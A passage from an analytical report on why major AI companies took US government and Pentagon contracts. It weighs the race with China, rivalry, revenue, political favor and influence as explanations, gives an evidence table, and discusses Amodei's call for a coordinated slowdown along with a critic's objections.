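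The contracts do not appear to have pushed OpenAI or Anthropic to train more powerful systems sooner than they otherwise would have. Commercial demand was already pushing them to do that. This makes the common worry that government contracts will speed up AI development less pressing, but there is still reason to worry that competition for government customers will weaken the safeguards on existing models.

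### Whether belief in powerful AI mattered

Anthropic expressed the strongest belief that powerful AI was near. It told the White House in March 2025 that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and that someone would build them during Trump's term. OpenAI wrote a week later that the American industry was approaching AGI but gave no date. Google's leaders had cited global competition, and Meta had wanted American open models to become the world's standard, a goal that would make sense even if AI never got much better.

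All four companies still went into defense work within about 13 months of each other. Google signed the same kind of Pentagon agreement as Anthropic, charged civilian agencies less than Anthropic did, and later accepted looser terms. So a company could do any of this without saying that powerful AI was near. But executives may believe things they leave out of official documents, and four companies are a small sample.

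The belief seems to have made more difference to how Anthropic behaved after it entered the market. It gave up revenue to keep Claude from Chinese-controlled firms, and it argued for chip controls after the president turned against them. Both choices make more sense if the next two or three years will decide who leads. A company that expected slow progress would have less reason to lose revenue or oppose the president for a temporary advantage.

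But the belief that powerful AI is close also led to calls for restraint. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making their models safer. The Straits Times reported that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government over the risks and that Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Someone who thinks powerful AI is close can conclude that the United States must hurry, that everyone must slow down, or, like Amodei, that democracies should slow down together while keeping their lead.

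The education writer Stefan Bauschard doubted that this last position is coherent. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need the means to defend themselves. But he objected that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asked which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He also asked why a somewhat better model would outweigh factories, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

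This objection mainly concerns the strength of the argument, and people can sincerely act on a weak argument. But it also makes motives harder to test. If no one defines the lead, almost anything sold to an American agency counts as helping to keep it, from drone defense to a program that fills in travel forms. Anyone can then cite the race between states to explain every sale, including those a company would have made anyway.

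### Where the explanations overlap

The ratings in the table reflect whether each explanation would have led an observer to expect what the companies did. "Possible" means the conduct gives the explanation little support but does not count against it.

| Conduct | Race between states | Race between companies | Revenue | Political favor | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its military ban (2024) | Possible | Possible | Expected | Possible | Unexpected |
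| Pentagon agreements with $2 million committed | Expected | Expected | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Models for a dollar or less per agency | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| OpenAI seeks relief from state laws, citing China | Expected | Possible | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled customers | Expected | Possible | Unexpected | Expected | Possible |
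| Anthropic keeps opposing chip sales to China | Expected | Possible | Possible | Unexpected | Possible |
| Anthropic shares its nuclear safeguards | Possible | Unexpected | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (2026) | Possible | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Expected |
| OpenAI signs hours later | Possible | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible |

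The low prices and the Pentagon agreements are among the least informative evidence because nearly every explanation predicts them, even though they drew the most attention as signs of a race. Anthropic's costly choices are more informative, and they suggest that revenue and rivalry are not its main motives. The motives of OpenAI, Google and xAI are harder to tell apart because these companies have not faced a comparable public test, or avoided one by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms.

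For those three, it is especially hard to tell whether the race between states or the pursuit of political favor is the better explanation. When an administration prioritizes beating China, a company that believes in the contest and one that only wants to please officials will write much the same letter. A disagreement with the White House about China would distinguish the two motives, as Anthropic's stand on chips did.

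Rivalry and revenue also overlap as explanations, because winning a customer usually means taking one from a competitor. They differ when a company spends money to beat a rival for business it never expects to be profitable. Renewal prices and production contracts over the next two years should help show whether that happened. If Google or xAI still charges agencies less than a dollar long after agency staff have come to depend on the product, rivalry or politics will be a better explanation than ordinary salesmanship.
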